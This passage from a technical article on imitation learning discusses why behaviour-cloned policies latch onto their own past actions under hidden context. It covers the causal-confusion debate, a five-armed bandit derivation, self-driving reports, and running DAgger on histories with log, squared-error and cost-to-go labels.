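| Hopper | 92% | 15% | 16% | 63% |
| Walker2d | 97% | 15% | 24% | 89% |
| HalfCheetah | 103% | below 0 | 61% | 95% |
| Ant | 80% | 55% | 75% | 95% |

The two groups used different experts and networks, so not all of the drop from the first column to the second comes from the hidden velocities. It is safer to compare cloning with DAgger within the work of Wen and colleagues. History helped their clones in five of six tasks even though the clones were also copying their past actions, so an improvement from history does not prove that a learner is using that history well.

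Spencer and colleagues suspect that weak models explain part of the gap. They note that one of Wen and colleagues' variants, a clone with a penalty on how much information passes through the network, earned about as much reward as DAgger in many of the tasks. This is true of Ant and HalfCheetah, but on Hopper and Walker2d the variant earned less than half as much as DAgger with 1,000 queries.

### The dispute over causal confusion

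De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the failures differently. They describe two cloned drivers, only one of which can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the car brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The clone that sees the light may learn to brake only when it is on, even though braking causes the light. They call this causal misidentification, meaning that the clone fails because it is wrong about which inputs cause the expert's actions.

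The idea was tested on two control tasks and three Atari games, using pairs of clones that had the same network design and were trained on the same recordings. One clone in each pair also received the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a number on the screen. All the clones reached near-zero error on held-out recordings. With more training recordings, the clones without the previous action approached the expert's reward, while those with it needed many more recordings or never caught up. In Pong, the clone with the extra input had the lower held-out loss but played worse.

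Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing in these experiments was hidden. A confounder here means an unobserved common cause, but the data included the previous state and action. With unlimited recordings covering every combination of inputs, a flexible enough clone would learn the right rule, so they attribute the errors to finite data or to a learner that cannot represent the expert. They also report that when they repeated such experiments with better optimisation and other networks, the weak clones did reasonably well.

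In their own experiments, adding the previous action to the input lowered the average reward from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant, and changed it little on five other tasks. Both drops were smaller than the spread in reward, so these results are weak evidence either way.

Much of their argument depends on the recordings covering every combination of inputs, which a competent expert's recordings rarely do. The car stopping on a dry road shows that finite data and a limited learner are not the only possible causes of error. Constant braking and v²/(2x) both fit every recording, the network can represent either, and no number of further recordings from the same driver will distinguish them. De Haan and colleagues are right that a clone can learn the wrong rule in such a case, and that more of the same data may not help.

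Spencer and colleagues are right that this is ordinary covariate shift, which labels on the learner's own states can correct. De Haan and colleagues' own results support this, since DAgger recovered good performance with the previous action in the input, although it needed hundreds of queries on one control task and tens of thousands on Hopper. De Haan and colleagues' causal method needed far fewer, so their diagnosis can still help save labels.

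Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, consider an expert who knows something about the task that the learner does not. In the recordings, the expert's past actions are evidence about this hidden variable. In use, the past actions are the learner's own and give no evidence about it, but a clone treats them as if the expert had chosen them. Ortega and colleagues argue that this bias remains however expressive the model and however large the dataset, even if the data contain every possible sequence of actions and observations. They distinguish it from the problem DAgger was designed for. If nothing is hidden and the learner can predict the expert's actions exactly, DAgger adds little, but with a hidden variable, training requires the expert's answers on the learner's own histories.

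Spencer and colleagues accept this for a true hidden confounder, so the two positions are compatible. Ortega and colleagues are right about hidden variables, but their argument does not apply to experiments in which the learner saw everything. They also expect the bias to be negligible when the observations identify the task well enough, and Swamy and colleagues found settings with hidden context in which a clone still matched the expert.

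Retraining with the hidden context as an input distinguishes between the two explanations. It removes the bias that Ortega and colleagues describe, but a clone that brakes only when the dashboard light is on would still fail.

### Reports from self-driving

Driving researchers described these failures long before this debate. Muller, LeCun and colleagues, who built an off-road robot in the mid-2000s, chose not to feed it several successive camera frames because the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle so well that a network would copy it. In a passage that Bagnell quotes, they give a prediction rather than a measured result: "the robot would simply turn in circles".

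*ChauffeurNet* (2018), by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo, describes a similar risk with stop signs. A network that sees the car's past motion may learn to stop only when the car is already slowing down, and so never stop. The team hid the past motion in half of the training examples. They also added artificial variations on the expert's driving, which they considered key to avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

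A stop sign is in plain view, so this example doesn't require missing context. Neither does a lane-change example in Bagnell's slides, where a classifier agrees with human drivers 99% of the time but continues lane changes that it should abort. The classifier's inputs include traffic, the distance to the exit and its own previous decision.

De Haan and colleagues reprint a comparison by Dequan Wang and others from a realistic driving game. Two clones had the same design, but only one saw the car's past positions. That clone predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove worse, with about 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and more than twice as many interventions. This pattern fits a learner that relies on its past, but the comparison does not show whether the clones lacked anything the expert knew.

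More recent work has found that the same shortcut scores well on standard driving datasets. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) cites evidence that a simple network relying on the car's own motion can outscore much more elaborate systems. In the recordings, where a car goes next depends heavily on how it is already moving. The paper's benchmark pairs one second of real driving from Waymo's data with several different destinations, reached by going straight, turning or changing lanes. A planner that only extrapolates its past will head the same way whatever the destination. This is a good test for copying, but not for missing context, because the planner is told where to go.

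*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing for missing context. The expert was a program that read the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians from a simulator. The learner saw one camera image, its own speed and a navigation command. A car that has stopped at a light usually stays stopped at the next moment, so the learner came to associate low speed with not accelerating, and sometimes it never started moving again. The learner received no past frames, so a single speed reading was enough to cause this.

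Codevilla and colleagues also varied the amount of data, from 2 to 100 hours of driving. With more data, a larger share of episodes failed because the car stood still, and the best results in most conditions came from only 10 hours. If a shortage of recordings caused these failures, more data should have reduced them. But all the recordings came from one simulated town, so the extra hours may have added little variety. Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image helped but didn't solve the problem. They never gave the learner the expert's extra information, so we can't tell from their results whether missing context or a lack of variety caused the failures.

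The *LEAD* experiment is better evidence that missing context matters in driving, because Nguyen and colleagues changed only the expert. However, part of the learner's gain may have come from the expert's more cautious driving.

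## Why cloning from recorded histories makes a learner repeat itself

On the icy road, the cloned learner guessed once that it did not need to brake at 50 metres, and then drove as if the road were dry. Every history it trained on came from a driver who could see whether there was frost, so not braking in those histories was evidence of a dry road. The learner drew the same inference from its own guess.

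Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) call it causal delusion in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. It usually produces latching. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this delusion from the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues describe, which requires no hidden variable.

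### Prize or frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. A model then learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model is a faultless predictor of the expert. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened a box, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right every time. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random according to those probabilities and then predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the real chance is one half.

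Write c for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. The model conditions on a, which amounts to counting how often the prize was in box 1 among the records where the expert opened box 1:

P(c = 1 | a = 1) = 1.

The correct calculation treats a as an intervention, meaning an action chosen without any access to c. The notation for this is do(a):

P(c = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(c = 1) = 1/2.

Conditioning uses every link between c and a in the records, including the fact that c determined the expert's choice. Intervening removes that link and keeps only the effects of a on what happens next. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the same gap as the difference between the observational distribution that demonstrations come from and the interventional distribution that a learner produces when it acts for itself. If the learner can see c, the two calculations agree, because the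 choice of box adds no information about c.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the error in a trained network. The game is a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five change from game to game. The experts know the whole code and never need a second attempt. A small network trained on their games can learn the ten fixed settings but has to guess the other five.

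Douglas and colleagues then compared the network's predicted chance that the lock would open with the true chance. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they agree, was 1.39. Further training on the network's own games, with the failures marked as failures, cut it to 0.18. The network became much better at predicting its failures, but its share of correct solutions rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model or more expert games would not have helped, since the problem was not in the network's predictions about the experts.

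A mistaken belief leads to repetition when the expert keeps doing the same thing within each context, as the driver does by continuing along a dry road. It can lead to a different error with the padlock experts, who never go back to try another combination, so a faithful clone would stop too early.

### Two ways to update a belief

A learner that acts many times can use its history to work out the context. Its belief is the probability it gives to each context c, given the history so far. Swamy and colleagues compare two formulas for this belief. In the notation used for the icy road, they are

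p_off(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | sᵢ, c) · P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

p_on(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c),

where the products run over all earlier steps i = 1, …, t − 1, and ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over all contexts. (Both assume that the starting state does not depend on c.)

The formulas differ only in the factor π_E(aᵢ | sᵢ, c), the probability that the expert would have taken the recorded action in context c. The off-policy belief p_off includes this factor, which is correct if the expert took the actions. If the learner took them, the factor should be left out, because the learner had no access to c except through the history. The on-policy belief p_on therefore omits it, which amounts to treating every past action as an intervention.

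Past actions still matter in p_on, because the meaning of the environment's response depends on which action was taken. The only thing p_on leaves out is the evidence that the choice of action itself gives about the context.

Either belief gives a policy if one averages the expert's action probabilities over the contexts:

π_off(a | hₜ) = Σ_c p_off(c | hₜ) · π_E(a | sₜ, c),

and likewise π_on with p_on. A cloned network contains neither formula, but it learns to behave like π_off anyway. Under the log loss, the best possible prediction after a given history is the frequency with which the expert took each action after that history in the recordings. By the rules of probability, that frequency is π_off. More recordings and a larger network therefore bring the clone closer to π_off, including its mistaken use of its own actions.

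Vuorio and colleagues confirmed this with a recurrent network, which remembers the episode so far. They generated new expert data for every training update, so the network could not overfit a small dataset. Its action probabilities closely matched π_off, both on the expert's histories and on its own. It did much worse than the expert on its own histories.

Removing past actions from the input doesn't solve the problem, because the learner can often infer them from the state. For example, a car still travelling at 10 m/s at 45 metres has clearly not been braking.

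π_on is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard method for acting under uncertainty in which the agent draws a context at random from its current belief, then acts as the expert would in that context. Ortega and colleagues note that π_on converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions. Training a learner towards π_on requires different labels, such as those from their counterfactual teaching, in which the expert labels histories that the learner produced.

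### One pull of a five-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot-machine arms whose payoffs the player has to discover. In the version Ortega and colleagues use, one of five arms is the best for the whole episode. It pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The learner sees only the pulls and payoffs. The problem has a single state, so a bad pull never prevents the learner from trying another arm.

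Suppose the learner pulls arm 1 and gets nothing. The table shows both updates.

| Context | Belief before | Chance the expert pulls arm 1 | Chance arm 1 pays nothing | Belief if the action counts as evidence | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 is best | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Another given arm is best | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

For arm 1, the off-policy product is 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03. For each other arm, it is 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The five products add up to 0.09, so arm 1's share is 0.03/0.09, or about 0.33. Without the expert's probabilities, the product is 0.05 for arm 1 and 0.15 for each other arm. These add up to 0.65, so arm 1's share is about 0.08.

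A failed pull of arm 1 raises the clone's belief in that arm. The clone's chance of pulling arm 1 again rises from 20% to 27%, whereas under π_on it falls to 14%. The clone counts the pull as 6 to 1 evidence for arm 1 over any other arm, and the failure as only 3 to 1 evidence against it, so each failed pull doubles the ratio of its belief in arm 1 to its belief in any other arm. The belief in arm 1 reaches 0.50 after two failures and 0.67 after three, and with these numbers further failures on arm 1 can only raise it.

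In one sample run that Ortega and colleagues print for the off-policy formula, the learner pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and arm 3 paid only 5 times. Given that record, the off-policy formula makes arm 3 about 31 billion times as likely as arm 1 to be the best. The on-policy formula makes arm 1 about 20,000 times as likely as arm 3, even though the learner never pulled arm 1. In two other runs with the off-policy formula, the learner settled on arm 1 once and on arm 2 once. In all three runs with the on-policy formula, the learner ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

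### When feedback cannot correct the belief

In Swamy and colleagues' general version of the problem, the bandit has K arms, the expert pulls a wrong arm with probability εexp, and the feedback is wrong with probability εobs. The numbers above correspond to K = 5, εexp = 0.4 and εobs = 0.25. A simplified derivation shows when a clone will latch.

Suppose the learner keeps pulling one wrong arm. Track the logarithm of the ratio between its belief in that arm and its belief in the best arm. Counting the pull as evidence adds the same amount every time:

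ln[(1 − εexp)(K − 1)/εexp].

The feedback is negative with probability 1 − εobs, and then it subtracts ln[(1 − εobs)/εobs]. With probability εobs it is positive by mistake and adds the same amount. On average, each pull therefore subtracts (1 − 2εobs) ln[(1 − εobs)/εobs]. Belief in the wrong arm grows in the long run if

ln[(1 − εexp)(K − 1)/εexp] > (1 − 2εobs) ln[(1 − εobs)/εobs].

With K = 5 and εexp = 0.4, the left side is ln 6 = 1.79. At εobs = 0.25, the right side is 0.55, so the learner latches. At εobs = 0.05, it is 2.65, so the learner eventually gives up the wrong arm. If the learner ignores its own choices, the left side is zero, and the learner recovers at any εobs except 0.5, where the feedback gives no information.

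This is too pessimistic about the clone in one respect. A learner following π_off doesn't pull one arm forever. Even when it is almost certain of an arm, it pulls the others as often as the expert would by mistake, and some of those pulls count in favour of the best arm. Including them moves the boundary, but both worked examples stay on the same side of it. For K = 5 and feedback that is right more often than not, the two versions of the calculation give these limits:

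| Expert's error rate εexp | Feedback error above which the learner latches, if it pulls only one arm | The same limit, if it also copies the expert's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | never latches | never latches |

A learner can latch, meaning it keeps repeating its past actions, even when it clones an expert who is good by most standards. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the clone latches when as little as 3% of the feedback is wrong.

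Swamy and colleagues mapped the boundary by simulation, with K = 5, 2,000 steps per episode and 100 trials. Their learners computed their beliefs directly, with or without the expert's action probabilities, so no neural network or shortage of data affected the results. The simulation also made learners pull a random unintended arm with probability εexp. A learner passed if, at the end, its frequency of choosing the best arm was within 0.12 of the expert's.

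The on-policy learner passed everywhere except at εobs = 0.5. The off-policy learner passed in only part of the range, and at the edge of that part a slight change in either error rate made it fail. Swamy and colleagues call these sharp changes phase transitions. In the setting they examine closely, the off-policy learner repeated its first arm indefinitely, so it matched the expert in only about one episode in five, the rate expected from chance.

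The derivation explains why the boundary is sharp. Over a long episode, the outcome depends on whether the average change per pull is positive or negative. An average gain of 0.1 adds 200 to the logarithm over 2,000 pulls, while random variation in the feedback typically adds or subtracts only about 60 when εobs is near 0.1. The derivation is unlikely to give the exact location of the published boundary because it leaves out the extra exploration and the early steps, when the belief is still spread over several arms and luck matters more.

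This sensitivity is a practical problem because a clone could pass every test and then latch after a sensor deteriorates slightly or someone replaces the demonstrator with a more consistent one.

### Why a noisier expert helps

The table shows that the clone tolerates worse feedback when the expert makes more mistakes. A pull by an expert that often errs is weaker evidence about the best arm, so the clone also gives its own pulls less weight. At εexp = 0.8 the expert pulls all five arms equally often, so its pulls provide no evidence and p_off equals p_on. Vuorio and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the randomness of the expert and of the environment. The off-policy formula matched the expert only where the expert's randomness outweighed the environment's.

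Swamy and colleagues attribute the benefit to a lower density ratio. A careless expert sometimes pulls a wrong arm, sees it fail and goes back to the best one, so the recordings contain the recoveries the clone will need.

However, matching a careless expert has little value. When feedback is wrong a quarter of the time, the clone stops latching and matches the expert only if the expert picks the wrong arm on at least 57% of pulls, or 70% by the simpler calculation.

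A better option is to disturb the executed actions but record the ones the expert intended, as DART does for a different reason. The actions in the history are then weaker evidence about the context, but the labels are just as good. If the disturbance replaced every action with a random one, a clone trained on the expert's intended actions would learn π_on exactly. That would rarely be practical on a real robot, but smaller disturbances would also reduce the problem.

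### When the observations reveal the context

Informative observations can make the delusion negligible, as Ortega and colleagues expect, and the formulas show why. If the bandit's feedback were never wrong, a single failure would multiply the belief in the pulled arm by zero, and further pulls could not raise it. In many tasks the observations nearly identify the context, as they would for the car if its camera showed snow on the fields.

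Accurate sensors are not enough, though, because the learner may act many times before it reaches a situation where they are useful. Vuorio and colleagues point out that large delusions can arise when the context always affects the expert but affects the environment's response only in some states. For example, a car that is not braking moves the same way on ice as on a dry road, so after the learner carries on at 50 metres, p_on still gives ice a probability of one half. The driver never carries on on an icy road, so p_off gives ice a probability of zero, and no later evidence can change that.

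The problem is almost as bad when the driver is slightly careless. If the driver overlooks the frost in 1% of decisions, as in the earlier example, each decision to carry on multiplies the learner's odds against ice by 100. The learner makes 30 of these decisions between 50 and 20 metres, so by the time it brakes and the car fails to slow properly, its odds against ice are 10⁶⁰ to 1.

The importance of feedback noise also casts doubt on Swamy and colleagues' experiment with the running robot, in which history lowered the reward of a clone that saw only whether it was above or below its target speed. Vuorio and colleagues built a similar task, and their clone with memory did as well as DAgger. They suggest that the earlier clone may have suffered from ordinary covariate shift because it had little data (25 demonstrations, while theirs had an unlimited supply). The two clones also differed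 in memory, since the earlier one saw only the last five steps.

The clone fell behind once Vuorio and colleagues made the speed indicator random 20% of the time. That fits the belief account, because a learner can soon narrow down the target speed from an indicator that is always right. It also means the original result is weak evidence of latching due to hidden context.

Vuorio and colleagues found the same failure in two other simulated tasks: a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, and a four-legged robot running to a hidden goal. In all three tasks, even with unlimited data, the clones did much worse than an otherwise identical learner that could see the context. DAgger quickly approached that learner's performance. However, the researchers added the noise specifically to make the clones rely on past actions, so the results show that trained networks can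 have this problem but don't establish how common it is.

### Hidden plans are different

A learner should sometimes treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose c is only the expert's arbitrary plan, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and has no effect on how the environment responds or on what counts as success. A clone that has started to the left will infer the left-hand plan from its own movements and correctly keep going left. Here π_off reproduces the expert's distribution over whole episodes exactly, because the environment's factors do not depend on c. Under π_on, the belief would stay at 50% for each plan, and the learner might swerve back and forth until it hit the obstacle.

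*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) makes a related point about robots, whose past actions can set a speed or strategy that later actions should follow. So before ignoring a learner's past actions, one has to ask whether the hidden variable affects anything besides the expert's behaviour.

This matters for interpreting Park and Levine's robot tasks, in which the expert follows a hidden plan but the physical state is visible. A clone that fitted the expert's full histories perfectly would do as well as the expert, yet adding history made their clones worse, even with unlimited data. The likely cause is a small error in the fit that grows as the learner enters histories unlike the recorded ones. It cannot be a mistaken belief about the environment, because the plan does not affect the environment. Park and Levine offer two explanations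 for the harm from added history but have not settled which is right. The network may have learned to output its previous action as a shortcut, or a larger input may give it more ways to encounter something unfamiliar.

### Measuring reliance on past actions

Torne and colleagues measured copying in three simulated manipulation tasks. They predicted each action from the one before it, much as Wen and colleagues did, and divided the prediction error for the expert by the error for the learner. A ratio above 1 means that the learner's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's are.

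Older policies, trained by regression to output a single best action, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, which are now common in robotics, had ratios far below 1, even though they received a long history. They also did worse with 16 steps of history than with almost none in further simulated tasks, which too much copying cannot explain. When Torne and colleagues trained the same policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, the ratio moved close to the expert's and success rates rose. The policies had therefore been making too little use of their past.

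*BPP* (2026) adds that long sequences of observations can mislead a robot policy even when its inputs exclude past actions, because it can learn other irrelevant patterns across the sequence.

A ratio near 1 does not rule out self-delusion either. In the five-armed bandit, the expert repeats its previous pull 40% of the time. A clone that has settled on the wrong arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1, so it also repeats itself 40% of the time. The on-policy mismatch would reveal the error.

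## Running DAgger on histories, step by step

A clone trained on recorded histories learns π_off, which treats the learner's own actions as evidence about the hidden context. Learning π_on instead requires expert labels on histories the learner produced. DAgger already collects expert labels on the states the learner visits, and extending it to histories requires little new theory.

### The history as the state

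We treat the pair (hₜ, c) as the state. The present situation sₜ is the last entry in hₜ, so the pair contains everything that affects what happens next. The expert's action depends on both hₜ and c, while the learner's policies are those that use only hₜ.

Ross and colleagues never assume that Π, the set of policies the learner can choose from, contains the expert. So their bound on the extra cost, uTε_N plus a constant, carries over to histories. The only change is that ε_N is now the average loss of the best single history policy on the histories that the learners produced. The proof still works because the expert who takes over from the learner still knows c.

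The recoverability u now has to cover the worst context. Missing one decision at 50 metres carries no penalty on a dry road, but on ice the car travels a metre too far before braking. It then reaches the line at 1.4 m/s and spends 14 decisions past it before stopping, so u is at least 14.

Under the 0–1 loss, Tε_N is the expected number of disagreements per episode. If a learner can work out the context after about three disagreements and then match the expert, the bound on its extra cost is about 3u, whether the episode has 50 steps or 5,000.

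### Errors that more data cannot remove

With a hidden context, ε_N usually has a floor above zero. The best a learner can do under the 0–1 loss is to pick the expert's most probable action given the history. Its chance of disagreeing with the expert after history h is therefore at least

1 − max_a Σ_c p_on(c | h) · π_E(a | s, c).

At the first decision on the icy road, this is one half, however many episodes the learner trains on.

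Part of the floor can come from the expert's own randomness. The lowest achievable log loss after a history splits exactly into

H(a | h, c) + I(a; c | h).

The entropy H is the loss that would remain if the learner knew c. The mutual information I is the extra loss from not knowing it. In the five-armed bandit from the previous section, the lowest log loss before the first pull is ln 5, or 1.61. Of this, 1.23 comes from the expert pulling a wrong arm 40% of the time, and 0.38 comes from the hidden context. One pull by the learner lowers the loss only to 1.59 on average, but over many pulls the loss falls towards 1.23. The learner imitates the expert more closely as the episode goes on, if the history eventually reveals the context.

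### The procedure

DAgger on histories needs an expert that knows the context when it labels, and somewhere to run the learner:

1. Draw a context c from p(c) and start an episode.
2. Let the current learner choose every action from its own history hₜ.
3. At each step, save hₜ together with the true state sₜ and the context c.
4. Ask the expert what it would do in sₜ, given c.
5. Add the history and the expert's answer to the dataset. Leave c out of the learner's input.
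6. After a batch of episodes, retrain the history policy on the whole dataset.
7. Repeat with new contexts, then return the policy that does best in fresh episodes that it runs alone.

In a simulator, c is available without extra measurement. On a real car, someone would have to record it separately, for example with a friction sensor whose readings only the expert can see.

Each step now has two actions, the one the learner took and the one the expert recommends. The history must continue with the learner's action, since that action produced the next state. Standard training code for sequence models can easily get this wrong, because it uses one sequence as both the input and the prediction target. If it puts the expert's actions into the history, the learner trains on histories that never occurred.

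The training contexts also have to come from the distribution the learner will meet in use. If half of real mornings are icy but 90% of training episodes are, the learner will start every approach by assigning ice a 90% probability. A designer can oversample icy episodes to give the learner more practice on them, but then has to reweight the examples.

Forward training extends to histories in the same way, with a separate history policy for each step.

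### Why these labels give the right belief

Consider how often a given context, history and label occur together in the data. If π̂ ran the episode and the expert's label at step t is ā, the probability is

p(c) · Πⱼ [π̂(aⱼ | hⱼ) · P(sⱼ₊₁ | sⱼ, aⱼ, c)] · π_E(ā | sₜ, c),

where the product runs over the earlier steps j. The learner chose each aⱼ without seeing c, so its factors π̂(aⱼ | hⱼ) are the same for every context. They cancel when one calculates the probability of each context given the history. Only p(c) and the environment's responses remain, and these make up the on-policy belief p_on. Among all occurrences of a history, the expert therefore gives label ā with frequency π_on(ā | hₜ).

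The cancellation also explains why DAgger can keep data from earlier rounds. A poor early learner and a good later one reach different histories, but whenever they reach the same history, the expert's labels have the same distribution, so the old data do not contradict the new. Keeping old data can still make a network fit the new histories less well if it is too small to fit every history.

Ortega and colleagues reach the same result with counterfactual teaching. A network with memory predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert then reveals what it would have done. The loss is −log of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action, regardless of which action the network took. The expert's answer affects the loss but not the rest of the episode. Gradients must not flow back through the sampled action, because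 training has to treat it as an intervention.

Ortega and colleagues also train the network to predict observations, which they call factual teaching. They think the action loss alone might be enough to learn a policy. Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to Forward training with the log loss. Counterfactual teaching has the same target as DAgger on histories with that loss.

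### What the learner converges to under each loss

Suppose a lorry has stopped in the lane, and the road just beyond it is closed on one side. The expert knows which side is open and steers 20 degrees towards it. The learner's camera cannot see past the lorry, and both sides are equally likely to be open.

With the log loss, the learner's policy approaches π_on and steers left or right with probability one half each. This is Thompson sampling with a new draw from the belief at every decision. At ten decisions a second, the left and right turns would largely cancel, and the car might still hit the lorry. One remedy is to have the learner predict one second of the expert's steering at a time and carry out the whole sequence. It would then choose a complete manoeuvre with each draw, but would still pick the closed side half the time.

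With squared error, the learner approaches the expert's average action. For any steering angle a,

E[(a − ā)² | h] = (a − E[ā | h])² + Var(ā | h).

The variance does not depend on a, so the best choice is the mean of the expert's answers. At the lorry, −20 and +20 degrees have equal weight, so the mean is straight ahead. More rounds do not help, because straight ahead is the correct solution to the training problem. If the car needs to turn at least 15 degrees to get past, the learner will not turn sharply enough until its belief in one side reaches 87.5%. A network that outputs a probability distribution over angles avoids this averaging.

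The third option is to train on costs instead of actions. Q_E(s, c, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a once and then letting the expert finish the episode. AggreVaTe, a variant of DAgger by Ross and Bagnell, interrupts the episode at a random step, tries an action, lets the expert finish and records the total cost. The learner fits these totals by regression and then picks the action with the lowest predicted cost.

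Averaging does no harm here, because the learner should choose the action with the lowest average cost. Suppose the car has reached the last point at which it can avoid the lorry, and the learner can't tell which side is open. Steering to the wrong side or going straight costs 100, steering to the open side costs nothing, and an emergency stop costs 5. If each side is equally likely to be open, left and right average 50 each, so the learner stops. A learner trained on the expert's actions would never stop, because the expert can see which side is open and always steers there.

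The icy road example shows the same differences. Suppose only 30% of mornings are icy. The expert brakes at 1 m/s² from 50 metres on icy mornings and does not brake at that distance on dry ones. Assume that an unnecessary braking decision on a dry road adds 0.1 to the cost-to-go in lost time, while a missed one on ice adds 14. The average cost-to-go is then 4.2 for carrying on and 0.07 for braking.

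| Training signal | What a flexible enough learner approaches | Braking at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's action, 0–1 loss | The expert's most probable action | None |
| Expert's action, log loss | The belief-weighted mix of expert actions | 1 m/s², with probability 30% |
| Expert's action, squared error | The expert's average action | 0.3 m/s², always |
| Cost-to-go | The action with the lowest average cost | 1 m/s², always |

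Of these signals, only cost-to-go reflects how serious a mistake is. But it requires known costs and an expert that can finish episodes, and each trial usually gives a single label, whereas asking for the expert's action gives one at every step.

### The hallucinating oracle

Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, analyse training on cost-to-go with a clairvoyant oracle, an expert that sees the full state during training. To say what the learner imitates, they introduce an imaginary hallucinating oracle, which sees only the history. It computes a belief from the history and gives each action its average clairvoyant value. In the notation used here, with costs instead of their rewards, that average is

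Q̄(h, a) = Σ_c p_on(c | h) · Q_E(s, c, a).

Their Lemma 1 proves that imitating the clairvoyant oracle is equivalent to imitating the hallucinating one:

E[Q_E(sₜ, c, π(hₜ))] = E[Q̄(hₜ, π(hₜ))],

with both averages taken over episodes that π runs. The proof splits the joint probability of history and context into the probability of the history and the probability of the context given that history. The learner takes the same action in every context that shares a history, so one can average Q_E over the contexts first. This gives Q̄. The learner never has to compute a belief, because regression on many episodes does the averaging.

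Choosing the action with the lowest Q̄ is the QMDP policy, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed in 1995. Q_E is defined as if an expert who knows c takes over after one action, so the policy chooses actions as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. It therefore does not favour actions for the information they provide. Swamy and colleagues summarise the result by saying that interactive imitation over histories converges to QMDP. This is true with cost-to-go labels, but with action labels and the log loss, the method converges to Thompson sampling.

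The hallucinating oracle is a fairer standard than the clairvoyant one because it has only the learner's information. Choudhury and colleagues also bound how far a trained learner can fall short of it, but their proof uses Q̄ as if the hallucinating oracle would finish the episode, when Q̄ is defined with the clairvoyant oracle finishing it. This matters when two actions have almost the same Q̄ but one reveals much more about the context. A learner with a tiny regression error could then choose the less informative action and do much worse afterwards.

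Comparing the learner with the clairvoyant expert avoids this problem. Replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time, as in the proof of the uTε bound, gives

J(π) − J(π_E) = learning error + price of missing context,

learning error = Σₜ E[Q̄(hₜ, π(hₜ)) − min_a Q̄(hₜ, a)],

price of missing context = Σₜ E[min_a Q̄(hₜ, a) − V̄(hₜ)].

Here V̄(h) is the average cost if the expert takes over at h, before the learner acts. Better training reduces the learning error. The cost due to missing context depends on what can be inferred from the learner's histories, and in the icy example it is 0.07 for the decision at 50 metres.

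### When the expert's actions leak the context

The on-policy belief came from a calculation in which the learner chose every action. Standard DAgger often breaks this assumption, because the dataset keeps the expert-run first round and the mixing rate β may let the expert act in later rounds too. The expert's actions depend on c, so their probabilities no longer cancel. If the expert takes each action with probability β, the factor for action aⱼ becomes

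β · π_E(aⱼ | sⱼ, c) + (1 − β) · π̂(aⱼ | hⱼ).

This gives the off-policy belief at β = 1 and the on-policy belief at β = 0. Any value in between leaves some of the self-delusion in the labels, even though the expert labelled every history correctly.

A small β can have a large effect over a long history. Suppose half of mornings are icy, and an early learner always carries on between 50 and 20 metres, a stretch of 30 decisions. The expert takes over each decision with 10% probability. On ice, the expert brakes at least once during that stretch in 96% of episodes. Among approaches with no braking, the training data therefore contain 24 dry mornings for every icy one. A learner trained on these data will infer from its own failure to brake that the road is dry.

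The leak is often smaller when the expert runs whole episodes. If the expert runs half the episodes and the same learner runs the rest, a third of the approaches without braking are on ice, compared with the true figure of half. If the expert runs only the first of 20 rounds of equal size, the figure is 49%.

The leak may not stay this small. In the bandit, an episode run by the expert is about 12,000 times as likely to produce ten pulls of the same arm in a row as an episode run by a learner that picks arms at random. For such a history, a single round of demonstrations can outweigh many rounds of early learner data. Later rounds correct this only if the learner reaches those histories often enough.

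*Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the same method, makes the dependence explicit by defining the belief with respect to the policy that runs the episodes. But its algorithm runs episodes with a mixture of learner and expert, so the belief reflected in its labels differs from the one the learner should have when it acts alone.

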